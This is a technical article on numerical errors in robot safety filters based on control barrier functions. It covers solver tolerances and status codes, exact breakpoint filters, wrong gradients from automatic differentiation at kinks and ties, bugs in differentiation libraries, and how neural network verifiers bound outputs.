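Let h be the distance in metres between a robot's hand and a boundary around a person. With the error of 0.051 from OSQP's rule and γ = 0.5, h can fall to about −0.10, or 10 centimetres inside the boundary. An exact filter would allow no further approach at the boundary, but this one could let the hand continue at 5.1 centimetres per second. After two seconds the hand could be 6.4 centimetres inside. The constraint requires a faster retreat the further in the hand goes, and at 10.2 centimetres this offsets the error.

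| Software | Default tolerance | Error e with terms of size 50 | Lowest h with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSQP, called directly | 10⁻³ absolute, 10⁻³ relative | 0.051 | −0.102 |
| OSQP, called through CVXR | 10⁻⁵ absolute, 10⁻⁵ relative | 0.00051 | −0.00102 |
| qpax, called through cbfpy | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| qpax, called directly | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00001 | −0.00002 |
| MathWorks block | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | −0.000002 |

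The last three rows treat the tolerance as an absolute error. All the figures are worst cases, which assume that the error at every step equals the full tolerance and is in the unsafe direction. Solvers often stop with a much smaller error, but they return the status "solved" whether the error is small or barely within tolerance.

A larger γ reduces the incursion. With γ = 10, the same error of 0.051 lets the hand move only 5 millimetres past the boundary. But a large γ allows the hand to approach faster, so the filter must issue commands more often. MathWorks' *Barrier Certificate Enforcement*, which describes a Simulink block for control barrier functions, gives defaults of γ = 10 and one command every 0.1 seconds. With those defaults, the hand in the earlier wall example would cover the remaining distance in a single step.

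### Adding a margin

A designer can allow for solver error in the constraint a·u ≥ b by giving the solver the stricter constraint a·u ≥ b + e. If the solver violates the stricter constraint by no more than e, the command still satisfies the original one. The margin e must be large enough for the largest terms that can occur. Adding it makes those terms slightly larger, so rounding 0.051 up to 0.052 would be sensible in the example. Motor limits need a margin too. Clamping the command to the limits afterwards is unsafe because it can reduce a·u.

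The margin keeps the robot further from the boundary than necessary. With γ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.051, the hand would stop 10.2 centimetres short of the boundary if the solver were exact.

Tightening the constraint by e can also make the problem infeasible. Let M be the largest value of a·u that the motors can produce. The original problem has a solution when b ≤ M, while the stricter one needs b + e ≤ M. If M exceeds b by less than e, a safe command exists but the stricter problem has no solution. This happens when even the original constraint requires the motors to run close to their limits.

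Smaller tolerances reduce the margin. With both set to 10⁻⁶, the error in the example falls to 0.000051 and the incursion to a tenth of a millimetre. However, OSQP may need a very large number of iterations at low tolerances, and a controller has only a fixed time for each command. OSQP also offers "polishing", which is off by default. This step predicts which constraints hold with equality and solves one more set of linear equations. If the prediction is correct, the answer is highly accurate; otherwise, the solver returns its original result.

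*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses a margin that varies with h, to protect against disturbances in the command. The designer can make the margin large near the boundary and small deep inside the safe set, where there is little reason to intervene.

### What to do with each status

A solver returns a status along with its command. OSQP's *Status values and errors* explains that "solved inaccurate" means the result passed the stopping test only with tolerances ten times larger. In the example, the error could then reach 0.51 and h could fall to −1.02. These bounds don't apply if the solver runs out of iterations.

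| OSQP status | Current code | Older code | What the calling program should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1 | 1 | Recompute the constraints from the original data and apply the command only if they hold |
| Solved inaccurate | 2 | 2 | Make the same check, and use the fallback if it fails |
| Primal infeasible | 3 | −3 | Use the fallback, because the solver found no command that meets all the constraints |
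| Primal infeasible inaccurate | 4 | 3 | Treat the case as undecided and use the fallback |
| Iteration limit reached | 7 | −2 | Check the last command, and use the fallback if it fails |
| Time limit reached | 8 | −6 | Check the last command if there is time, and otherwise use the fallback |

An earlier version of OSQP's *Status values and errors* lists the older codes. Under those codes, a program that applied any command with a status above zero rejected results that had reached the iteration limit, but under the current codes it accepts them, along with results that have any infeasibility status. Comparing the status with the named constant for "solved" avoids this.

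OSQP's finding that a problem is infeasible also depends on a tolerance. To show that no solution exists, OSQP looks for a vector v of weights, one for each constraint. If Aᵀv is exactly zero and a certain weighted sum of the bounds is negative, say −s, the constraints contradict one another. OSQP accepts v if every entry of Aᵀv is within 10⁻⁴ of zero. The constraints then imply only that the absolute values of the entries of the command u add up to at least 10,000 × s. The calling program can check whether the motors' limits are too small to reach that total, in which case no permissible command exists.

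Some filters do not return the solver's status to the caller. In cbfpy's source code, the filter function receives a flag showing whether the solver converged, but it prints the flag only in a debugging mode and returns the command either way. The function's documentation describes that command as a "safe control input". The library's guidance for strict enforcement is to handle infeasible problems in a higher-level controller, but the function does not give that controller the flag. By default, the library also relaxes the constraint, so a command can violate it with a large penalty in the objective. According to the documentation, this "means that safety is not guaranteed".

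The MathWorks block outputs its last, possibly suboptimal command after 200 iterations. If the problem is infeasible, it normally outputs zero, which is a good fallback for a robotic hand that takes velocity commands, but a drone that receives zero thrust falls. The user can instead set the block to ignore either the safety constraints or the motor limits in that case. If the user selects both options, the block passes on the original command unfiltered. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*, from the 2026 release, nevertheless concludes from the optimisation at each step that control barrier functions "provide formal safety guarantees". That conclusion holds only if the problem is feasible and the command satisfies the inequality. A user would find out whether the solver reached such a command from the status output, which is off by default.

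### An exact test and a solver without a tolerance

Autenrieb and colleagues avoid the stopping rule altogether for a filter with one safety constraint and separate limits on each motor. Their exact feasibility test is the condition b ≤ M used above. If motor i accepts commands from ℓ_i to r_i, then

$$M = \max(a_1\ell_1, a_1r_1) + \dots + \max(a_n\ell_n, a_nr_n).$$

The test separates a lack of motor power from a failure of the solver, and it takes a single pass over the n motors.

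To find the best command, the algorithm replaces a search over n motors with a search over one number λ, which measures how hard to push towards safety. For each λ, the algorithm takes the proposed command p_i for motor i and calculates

$$p_i + \frac{\lambda a_i}{w_i},$$

where w_i is the cost of changing that motor's command. If the result lies outside the motor's limits, the algorithm clips it to the nearer one. As λ grows, each motor moves in the direction that helps the constraint until it reaches its limit. The total a·u therefore rises along straight segments, and its slope changes only when a motor starts to move or reaches its limit. The algorithm sorts these breakpoints, finds the segment on which a·u reaches b, and calculates λ with one division.

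For example, suppose two motors have limits of −1 and 1 and equal costs of 1, with a = (1, 2), a proposed command of zero and b = 2.8. A solution exists because the largest attainable a·u is 3. The command is (λ, 2λ) and a·u is 5λ until the second motor reaches its limit at λ = 0.5, where a·u is 2.5. Beyond that, only the first motor's command changes, so the slope of a·u with respect to λ falls to 1. a·u reaches 2.8 at λ = 0.8, so the best command is (0.8, 1).

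Each motor has at most two breakpoints, so n motors have at most 2n. A motor starts moving late only if its proposed command is beyond its limit on the unhelpful side, in which case it stays at that limit until λ is large enough to bring the command back into range. If every proposed command is within limits, there are at most n breakpoints. Clipping an out-of-range command before running the filter would make the motor move immediately, which can produce a worse answer.

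For proposed commands within the limits, the paper also gives a method that does not need sorting. It shares the correction among the motors, holds at their limits any motors that would exceed them, and redistributes the remaining correction among the others. In the example, the first attempt gives (0.56, 1.12), so the method holds the second motor at 1 and raises the first to 0.8. It needs at most n passes, because a motor that reaches its helpful limit never has to move away from it. Both methods can restrict how quickly each motor's command changes by solving for the change since the last command.

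### Accepting a command with interval arithmetic

All of this is exact only in real arithmetic, so Autenrieb and colleagues use the interval check described earlier to decide whether to accept a command. The check returns "verified feasible", "verified infeasible" or "unresolved", and the program can apply the command only if the result is "verified feasible". If the problem is verified infeasible, the program needs a fallback from outside the filter. If the result is "unresolved", a safe command may exist, but the program has not proved that it has one.

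The proof covers the stored values of a, b and the limits. An OSQP result that violates the constraint by 0.05 would fail this check, whatever status the solver returns.

When the filter intervenes, the optimal command normally lies exactly on the constraint, where a·u = b. Rounding makes the interval for a·u − b extend to both sides of zero, so the check cannot accept the command. The paper's backup command would often pass, but it drives every motor that affects the constraint to its limit. A designer can avoid the rejection by running the search with a slightly larger b than the check uses. In double precision, with terms of ordinary size, a margin of 10⁻⁹ would be more than enough, compared with 0.051 for OSQP in the earlier example. When b is close to M, even that margin may be unavailable, and the result can remain unresolved.

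### The benchmark and its limits

Autenrieb and colleagues tested their algorithms on 2,560 random problems with 4, 8, 16 or 32 motors. A quarter were comfortably feasible, a quarter were feasible by about 10⁻¹⁰, a quarter had b exactly equal to M, and a quarter were infeasible by about 10⁻⁸. They compared the results with those from two algorithms in quadprog, MATLAB's solver for quadratic programs. MathWorks' *quadprog* page shows that success in that solver also means meeting the constraints to within a tolerance, which is 10⁻⁸ in its example.

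The breakpoint method solved all 1,920 feasible problems and identified all 640 infeasible ones. Quadprog's active-set algorithm also solved every feasible problem, but its interior-point algorithm failed to report success on seven, all near the limit b = M. In five of these it could not compute a direction for its next step. The failures probably occurred because interior-point methods move through the inside of the feasible region, which shrinks to nothing as b approaches M. A program that read the solver's status would have detected them. The infeasible problems are arguably more worrying for a filter with loose tolerances. A command that misses the constraint by 10⁻⁸ easily passes OSQP's default test for constraint violations, so OSQP could report such a problem as solved.

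With 32 motors, the breakpoint method took a median of 0.054 milliseconds, while each quadprog algorithm took a little over 0.5 milliseconds. The breakpoint method encountered at most 39 breakpoints out of a theoretical maximum of 64. The benchmark measured its worst violation, the 5.63 × 10⁻¹² mentioned earlier, with an ordinary floating-point check, so the results do not show how often the interval check would leave commands unresolved or how long verification takes.

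The paper also simulates an aircraft with four control surfaces, using a simplified linear model of its pitch. The simulation deliberately sets the pilot's target above the limit of 0.24 radians on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The angle reached 0.412 radians without the filter but stayed within the limit at every recorded instant with it. The filter changed 1,088 of the 2,200 commands.

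The paper's guarantees do not cover the motion between those instants or errors in the model and the measured state. Having a safe command now does not ensure that one will exist a moment later. Limiting the number of breakpoints does not guarantee that the program finishes on time. Showing that would require analyzing the compiled code on the actual hardware, including how it handles values such as NaN.

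Motion between samples can enter the earlier calculation as another error. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies input-to-state safety to commands that a computer holds for a fixed time. For a hand moving at up to v metres per second, the distance h changes by at most vT during an interval of T seconds, so the right-hand side of the constraint changes by at most γvT. At 1 metre per second, with γ = 0.5 and 100 commands a second, this adds 0.005 to e, about a tenth of what OSQP's default tolerance contributed.

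### Other explicit filters

Robots often have several safety constraints at once, which the breakpoint method does not cover. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) describes a filter that starts with the constraints the proposed command violates and calculates the smallest correction that makes them all hold with equality. The filter accepts the result if it satisfies every other constraint and if none of the multipliers, one for each violated constraint, is negative. A negative multiplier means that there is a safe command closer to the proposed one. If either test fails, the filter tries other combinations of constraints until one passes both. The number of possible combinations rises from at most 56 with two motors and ten constraints to 1,351 with three motors and twenty constraints.

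In a simulation with two obstacles, this filter was on average 38.7 times faster than a standard solver, and their commands differed by at most 9.76 × 10⁻⁸. Its slowest step was only 5.3 times faster, which matters more for a controller with a deadline. Goel's certificate establishes optimality in real arithmetic and assumes that a safe command exists. The correction puts the violated constraints exactly at their limits, so rounding can make a strict floating-point comparison reject a correct answer. Allowing a tolerance in that comparison would bring back the error e, though probably a much smaller one.

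Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address whether a safe command will still exist later in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. They group constraints that restrict the same combination of motor commands. Each group reduces to lower and upper bounds on one number, and its constraints conflict only if the highest lower bound exceeds the lowest upper bound. For a linear system, a designer can work out in advance all the states in which the filter has a solution, then use a linear program to prove that these include every state the filter is supposed to handle. Linear program solvers also have tolerances, but this calculation happens before deployment, so there is time to check the proof in exact fractions. With suitable weights in the objective, the filter itself becomes a clamp, which still needs a check for NaN.

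Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) focus on execution time in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. At Bosch, they ran a filter on an electric motor drive that needs a command every 150 microseconds. They solved the optimisation problem in advance for all relevant states, so the drive only had to look up and evaluate the right formula. The worst-case execution time was 28.04 microseconds. Their constraint requires h at the next sample to be at least 1 − s times its present value, where s is between 0 and 1. This builds the sampling into the model, although an error of e in each step could still let h fall to −e/s. When the safe set is too complicated to solve the problem in advance, they offer a faster, learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

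## Wrong derivatives from automatic differentiation

In a filter's constraint a·u ≥ b, both a and b depend on the gradient of the safety function h. If the gradient is wrong, even an exact solver returns a command that satisfies the wrong constraint. The interval check does not catch this error, because it covers only the stored values of a and b. Programmers usually write code for h and leave the derivatives to automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks. The derivatives can be wrong because the tool has a bug, or because a correct tool differentiates something other than what the programmer intended.

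### Dual numbers and reverse mode

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each operation in a program as it runs. One way to do this is with dual numbers, which have the form a + bε, where ε is not zero but ε² is. The first part holds a value and the second its rate of change. They add and multiply like ordinary expressions:

$$(a+b\varepsilon)+(c+d\varepsilon)=(a+c)+(b+d)\varepsilon,$$

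$$(a+b\varepsilon)(c+d\varepsilon)=ac+(ad+bc)\varepsilon.$$

The second line is the product rule of calculus. For a function such as the sine, sin(a + bε) = sin(a) + cos(a)bε.

Suppose a robot must stay outside a round pillar of radius 1, so that h(x, y) = x² + y² − 1. The robot is at (2, 1) and moves with velocity (−1, 0). The program replaces x with 2 − ε, leaves y at 1, and computes

$$(2-\varepsilon)^2+1^2-1=4-4\varepsilon.$$

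So h is 4 and is falling at 4 per second, with only rounding error. A filter needs L_f h and every entry of L_g h, so it runs the code for h once along f and once along each column of g. According to Kamaldar (2026), in *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions*, each run takes at most four times as many operations as computing h alone.

This method, called forward mode, needs a separate run for every input to compute the whole gradient. Reverse mode runs the program once, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the result. In the example, a change in x² or y² changes h by the same amount. At (2, 1), x² changes four times as fast as x, and y² twice as fast as y, so the gradient is (4, 2). Its dot product with the velocity is −4, as before. A neural network may have billions of parameters but only one error score to reduce, so libraries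 such as PyTorch and TensorFlow mainly use reverse mode.

### Correct tools that differentiate the wrong function

Two programs can return the same value for every input and still have different derivatives. Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*, give this version of the function that returns its own input:

```
def g(x):
    if x == 0:
        return 0
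    else:
        return x
```

The true derivative is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, the program returns a constant, so automatic differentiation gives 0.

If the code for the distance h in the earlier wall example contained this branch, the constraint at the wall would become 0·u ≥ 0. Every command would satisfy it, including one to move into the wall at full speed. The error occurs at only one point, but at ten commands a second the hand can land exactly on it.

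Programmers write such branches to save time on common inputs, so these inputs come up more often than they would by chance. For example, differentiating through the BLAS shortcut for multiplying by zero gives a zero derivative for the factor that is zero. A branch causes no error if both sides have the same derivative. If g returned sin(x) at zero instead of 0, the derivative there would be cos(0) = 1, which is correct. But a compiler may replace sin(0) with the constant 0 before differentiation, which brings the error back.

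Lookup tables cause the same problem over a wider range. A maths library can compute the sine by looking up the nearest stored value. The result may be accurate to the last digit, but it is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If a robot reads its distance to the nearest obstacle from a stored grid in the same way, its constraint becomes 0 ≥ −α(h), which every command satisfies until h is negative. The filter never intervenes while the robot is safe, and finds no solution once the robot has left the safe set. Interpolating between the entries fixes this, as does defining the sine in the tool as a single operation whose derivative is the cosine.

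Iterative methods can return an accurate value with an inaccurate derivative, because they stop once the value is accurate enough. Heron's method finds the square root of s by repeatedly replacing a guess r with the average of r and s/r. For s = 4 and a first guess of 1, the third round gives 2.0006, an error of 0.03%. The derivative with respect to s should be 0.25 but is 0.2509, an error of 0.36%. A better first guess can make the derivative much worse. If the program starts from 2 and first tests whether r² is close to s, it returns 2 without using s to calculate it, so the derivative is 0. This case is likely in controllers, which often start from the previous step's answer.

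The solution is to differentiate the equation instead of the loop. Differentiating r² = s with respect to s gives 2r · dr/ds = 1, so the derivative is 1/(2r), which the program can calculate once it has found r. Hückelheim and colleagues note that the tool Tapenade can treat loops in a similar way, with a separate stopping test for the derivative, but the user has to request this for each loop.

Rounding can also affect a derivative more than the function itself. Hückelheim and colleagues use the example of log(eˣ − 1), whose derivative is eˣ/(eˣ − 1). For x = 10⁻⁶ in float32, eˣ rounds to 1 + 2⁻²⁰, so eˣ − 1 is about 5% too small. This puts the logarithm off by only 0.3% but the derivative off by 5%.

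### A robot in the corner of a room

Safe regions often have corners, where h has no gradient at all. Suppose a room has walls at x = 1 and y = 1, and the command u = (u₁, u₂) sets a robot's velocity. The robot is safe as long as neither distance to a wall is negative, so a designer might use the smaller of the two:

$$h(x,y)=\min(1-x,\;1-y).$$

The gradient is (−1, 0) when the robot is nearer the first wall and (0, −1) when it is nearer the second. When the distances are equal, h has a kink, but the software still returns a gradient. The standard theory of control barrier functions no longer applies there because it requires h to be continuously differentiable.

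In the corner, h is zero, so the filter requires the gradient times u to be at least zero. If the tool returns the gradient of the first branch, the constraint is −u₁ ≥ 0. The command (0, 1) satisfies it but takes the robot through the second wall. If the tool splits the gradient equally, it returns (−½, −½), and the constraint is −½u₁ − ½u₂ ≥ 0. The command (−1, 1) satisfies this constraint but also takes the robot through the second wall. With the split gradient, the filter does change a proposed command of (0, 1), but only to (−½, ½), which still crosses the wall at half the speed.

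The filter can also fail when the robot is only near the corner. At (0.99, 0.98) the first wall is nearer, so a filter that uses only the gradient of h does not account for the second. It accepts the command (0, 1), and at 20 commands a second the robot moves 5 centimetres before the next command, which puts it 3 centimetres beyond the second wall.

### Ties and zero distances in PyTorch and JAX

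When values tie, the gradient PyTorch returns depends on how the programmer writes the minimum. PyTorch's *torch.amin* says that `amin` divides the gradient equally among tied values. So does `min` over a whole array, but `min` along one axis sends the whole gradient to a single value. A reply in the forum thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim* explains that this is because `min` along an axis also returns the position of the value it chose, and the gradient goes to that position. In the table, d is an array containing 1 − x and 1 − y.

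| Code for h | Gradient in the corner | An unsafe command that the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.min(d, dim=0)` | (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| `torch.min(d)` or `torch.amin(d)` | (−½, −½) | (−1, 1) |
| `torch.minimum(d[0], d[1])` | (−½, −½) | (−1, 1) |

When three distances tie, as in a corner under a ceiling, `amin` gives each distance a weight of a third, while applying `minimum` to two distances and then to the third gives weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half.

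Equal splitting makes sense for training. At a kink in a function like the minimum, PyTorch's general rule is to take the shortest of the valid gradients. A reply in another forum thread, *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, explains that this choice ensures a direction that improves the function. That is true in the corner, since moving along (−½, −½) takes the robot away from both walls. One such direction is enough for an optimiser but not for a safety filter, which has to exclude every unsafe direction.

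JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, also splits the gradient equally when the two arguments of `jnp.minimum` are tied. But the libraries differ at some kinks. *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that JAX returns a derivative of 1 for the absolute value at zero. PyTorch's rule gives 0. Neither is a bug, because the derivative does not exist there, but a filter could behave differently when moved from one library to the other.

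Automatic differentiation can return an invalid gradient for a distance. The usual formula for the distance between two points is √(p² + q²), where p and q are the differences in their coordinates. When the points coincide, the derivative of the square root is infinite and the derivatives of p² and q² are zero. The chain rule multiplies them, and infinity times zero is NaN. This can happen just as a robot touches an obstacle, if the program measures the distance to the nearest point on the obstacle's surface. Because h is zero, which is a valid value, a check on h alone will not detect the problem, and the NaN goes into the filter's constraint.

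Replacing the distance with a fixed value after it is computed does not always help. In reverse mode, the program still multiplies the derivative of the discarded square root by zero, and the product is again NaN. The programmer has to keep zero out of the square root or use the squared distance, as in the pillar example.

### Enforcing every nearly active constraint

Both answers from PyTorch let the robot leave the room, even though both are valid under the Clarke generalised gradient, the standard generalisation for functions with kinks. The Clarke gradient consists of the limits of the gradients at nearby points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. In the corner it contains (−1, 0), (0, −1) and every point on the line between them, which includes both of PyTorch's answers.

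Kamaldar proves that, for a minimum of smooth functions, a dual-number program that keeps the first of several tied values always returns a member of this set. The paper then uses a corner like the one above to show that enforcing the constraint only for that member does not guarantee safety. The result depends on the order in which the programmer lists the walls, because the filter enforces only the first tied wall.

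The solution is to give the filter a separate constraint for each wall that is nearly as close as the closest one. Let h_i be the distance to wall i and choose a margin δ > 0. The filter enforces

$$L_f h_i(x)+L_g h_i(x)u\ge-\alpha(h_i(x))$$

for every i with h_i(x) ≤ h(x) + δ. Kamaldar proves that the robot then stays in the safe set. The proof assumes that some command satisfies the constraints together and that the filtered command varies without jumps (strictly, that it is locally Lipschitz).

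The proof is by contradiction. If the robot left the safe set, some h_i would be the first to fall below zero. When that h_i reached zero, it would equal h. Because δ is positive, the filter would keep enforcing the constraint on h_i for a short time afterwards, which would prevent h_i from falling below zero.

In the corner, the two constraints are −u₁ ≥ 0 and −u₂ ≥ 0, which exclude both (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Kamaldar also simulates a robot in a square room with four target points outside the room. The robot slides along the walls and through the corners without leaving. The extra constraints need no extra derivatives, because the program already calculates every h_i to find the smallest.

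The choice of δ matters more than the theorem implies. Suppose the robot can move at up to 1 metre per second towards any wall, α(h) = 10h, and δ is 5 centimetres. A robot touching the first wall and 5.1 centimetres from the second can approach the second at full speed. At 4.9 centimetres, the second constraint applies and limits the speed to 0.49 metres per second. The command therefore jumps, which violates an assumption of the theorem. With δ = 10 centimetres, there is no jump, because a constraint starts to apply where it still allows 1 metre per second. The value of δ must also be at least the distance the robot can move between commands, which is 5 centimetres at 20 commands a second. Otherwise the robot could cross a wall before the filter enforces its constraint.

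A small positive δ also covers ties that rounding breaks. In float64, 1 − 0.9 is slightly less than 0.1, so a program may compute that a robot equally far from two walls is nearer to one of them.

For a room with four walls, it is simpler to enforce all the constraints all the time. Leaving some out becomes worthwhile when there are many. A hundred robots that must avoid one another have 4,950 pairs, each with its own constraint. Another option is to replace the minimum with a smooth function that is always slightly smaller, such as

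$$h_\tau=-\tau\ln\left(e^{-h_1/\tau}+e^{-h_2/\tau}\right).$$

This has a gradient everywhere, but it rounds off the corner. Where the two distances are equal, h_τ is τ ln 2 less than either distance, so with τ = 10 centimetres, the robot must stay about 7 centimetres from each wall in the corner. A smaller τ reduces the gap but makes the calculation less numerically stable.

Some constraints are alternatives, such as a robot passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The designer then takes the maximum of the two functions, and Kamaldar proves that, under similar assumptions, enforcing only the larger one is enough.

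### What a proof about neural networks leaves out

Kinks can cause wrong derivatives in practice even if they are rare among the real numbers. Several earlier proofs had established that automatic differentiation is correct for almost all real inputs, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and these could all be among the exceptions. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives an example of a program that adds a constant to x, so its derivative should be 1. At every number the computer can represent, automatic differentiation instead returns whatever value the programmer has chosen.

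Automatic differentiation is much more reliable for ordinary neural networks. Lee and colleagues prove that if every neuron has its own bias, an adjustable number added to its input, automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative with respect to the network's parameters wherever that derivative exists. Where it does not exist, the result is still a Clarke gradient if the tool uses a sensible value at the kink of each activation function, the function that each neuron applies to its input.

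They also show that the fraction of parameter settings where the derivative doesn't exist is at most the total number of kinks in the activation functions divided by the number of values a parameter can take. The common activation function ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, has one kink. For a network with a million ReLU neurons and 32-bit parameters, the fraction is therefore at most about 0.02%. With 16-bit parameters, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative.

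The biases are essential. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has no biases, always equals x, but its computed derivative at zero is 0 instead of 1 under the usual convention that ReLU has derivative 0 at zero. This is the same error as in the program with the special branch.

These results do not protect the robot, because the theorems concern derivatives with respect to a network's parameters, while a safety filter needs derivatives with respect to the robot's state. The theorems also cover only activation functions that act on one number at a time, and a minimum compares several. The bound weights every parameter setting equally, but a robot that keeps pressing against walls will spend much of its time near corners. Even if the theorems applied, they would guarantee only a Clarke gradient, which is not enough in a corner.

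The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Lee and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Bertoin and colleagues estimated the proportion of parameter settings where the choice of ReLU's derivative at zero changes the computed gradient for at least one example in a dataset. They found no such settings in their samples with 64-bit arithmetic, but with 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic the proportion was often large and sometimes reached 100%.

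### Bugs in the differentiation tools

Tools can also return wrong derivatives because of ordinary programming errors. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow with a program called ∇Fuzz. It generated 1,000 inputs for each library function and ran the function without differentiation, in reverse mode and, where available, in forward mode. It then checked whether the outputs matched and whether the gradients agreed with each other and with a numerical estimate. ∇Fuzz found 173 bugs. By the time the paper appeared, the developers had confirmed 144, including 117 they hadn't known about, and fixed 38.

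Of the confirmed bugs, 107 were in automatic differentiation: 46 in reverse mode only, 14 in forward mode only and 47 in both. Some caused crashes, but others silently produced wrong numbers. PyTorch's `trace` function adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A matrix with four rows and two columns has two such entries, but reverse mode returned a derivative of 1 for three entries. In JAX, the value returned by one indexing function changed from 1.0 to 4.0 when reverse mode was switched on.

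Another bug, in PyTorch's `hardshrink`, differs little from a pitfall. The function returns x if its absolute value exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of zero, it always returns x, so its derivative should be 1 everywhere, but both modes gave 0 at x = 0. The special branch caused the same error, but here the branch is in the library. PyTorch's developers confirmed it as a bug.

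Those library versions are now old, but this kind of software has long had silent errors. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) define a silent bug as one that produces wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. They examined 1,168 closed reports about Keras, the main programming interface to TensorFlow, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one, a model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it.

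More recent versions still contain such bugs. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, built TransFuzz, which uses language models to learn from old bug reports. It looks for functions that do a similar job to one with a known bug and tests them for the same mistake. TransFuzz found 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, 48 of them crashes and 31 silent. All the silent bugs were in PyTorch, the only library where Zhang and colleagues looked for them.

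Of the 31 silent bugs, 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common test for such libraries, would have missed 30 of the 31. Only one of the 31 was a wrong gradient, in the activation function `hardswish`. TransFuzz tested for many kinds of error while ∇Fuzz focused on derivatives, so this low count does not show that gradient bugs have become rare.

### How to check a gradient

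The most direct check is to change the input slightly and see how much the output changes. For a small step s, the central difference

$$\frac{f(x+s)-f(x-s)}{2s}$$

should be close to the derivative. If the step is too large, the curvature of the function distorts the result; if it is too small, rounding does. For a typical function with values around 1, a step of 10⁻⁵ in float64 gives an error of roughly 10⁻¹¹. In float32 the best achievable error is roughly 10⁻⁵, which could hide a small mistake in the gradient. In float16 the check can fail completely. Near 16, neighbouring numbers are 1/64 apart, so a step of 10⁻⁴ leaves the output unchanged and the estimate is zero.

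Another check compares forward mode with reverse mode. Let J be the matrix of all the derivatives of a function, v a small change in its inputs, and w a set of weights on its outputs. Forward mode calculates Jv and reverse mode calculates Jᵀw, so the two sides of

$$w\cdot(Jv)=(J^{T}w)\cdot v$$

should agree up to rounding. This comparison needs no step size, and it can detect errors such as the one in `trace`. But it tests the derivatives only in the chosen directions. If v changed only the first entry of the matrix, `trace` would pass. Choosing v and w at random makes such an accident unlikely.

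Comparing the results of forward and reverse mode cannot reveal an error that both share. Hückelheim and colleagues point out that most of the pitfalls they describe cause shared errors, because both modes differentiate the same unsuitable code.

| Error | Central differences | Forward against reverse mode |
|---|---|---|
| Special branch at x = 0, including `hardshrink` | Find it if the test uses exactly x = 0 | Misses it |
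| Lookup table | Find it if the step spans several entries | Misses it |
| Iterative method that stops early | Find it if the step is large enough to restart the iteration | Misses it |
| Extra entry in the derivative of `trace` | Find it | Finds it if v changes that entry |
| Split gradient in the corner of the room | Miss it | Misses it |

The two kinds of derivative can also disagree when neither is faulty. Hückelheim and colleagues consider the average of cos(ωt) over a long time interval. As the interval grows, the average approaches zero for any frequency ω, but its derivative with respect to ω keeps oscillating. Automatic differentiation computes this derivative correctly. Central differences with a fixed step skip over the oscillations and give zero, which a user would expect because the average itself approaches zero.

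Testing tools can have bugs too. Yang and colleagues found four in the libraries' functions for numerical differentiation. ∇Fuzz compares each point with five random neighbours and deliberately discards any point that appears to have no derivative, which would include the corner of the room. Together with another filter, this reduced false alarms among the gradient errors from 66.7% to 22.4%.

Central differences are no better there. Moving the robot by s towards the first wall changes h from 0 to −s, while moving it by s away leaves h at 0, because the robot is still touching the other wall. The estimated derivative is −½ for each wall, so the check returns (−½, −½). PyTorch gives the same gradient when it splits a tie, so the test passes.

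Checking the command is a better test of a safety filter than checking the gradient. A step s along u = (−1, 1) changes h from 0 to −s, so the command is unsafe. Each time it runs, the filter can calculate h at the position the robot should reach before the next command, and reject the current command if h is negative. This check needs no derivatives, so it can catch a wrong gradient whatever the cause, but it relies on the same code for h and the same model of the robot's motion as the filter.

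## Neural network verifiers that miss what the deployed network does

A safety filter computes a new command many times a second, so an error in one command may be small and brief. A neural network verifier runs only once, before deployment. If rounding makes its result wrong, the error may go unnoticed until the deployed network receives an input it gets wrong.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

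A verifier usually has to prove that a network gives the same label to a given image and to every image x whose pixels each differ from it by at most ε. To do so, it proves that the margin f(x), the network's score for that label minus its highest score for any other label, is positive for every such x. Limits on an output have the same form. To prove that a controller never steers beyond 0.4 radians, the verifier takes f to be 0.4 minus the size of the steering angle.

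Bound propagation starts from the range of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the margin f = 1.5 − a − b. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for both a and b, so its lower bound on f is −0.5, which is too low to show that the margin is always positive. The true minimum is 0.5, because a and b are never both positive.

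Better methods bound each neuron with a linear formula. Here a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels, so a + b is at most 1 and f is at least 0.5. If the lower bound is still negative, the verifier can split the region, such as into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and bound each part separately. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

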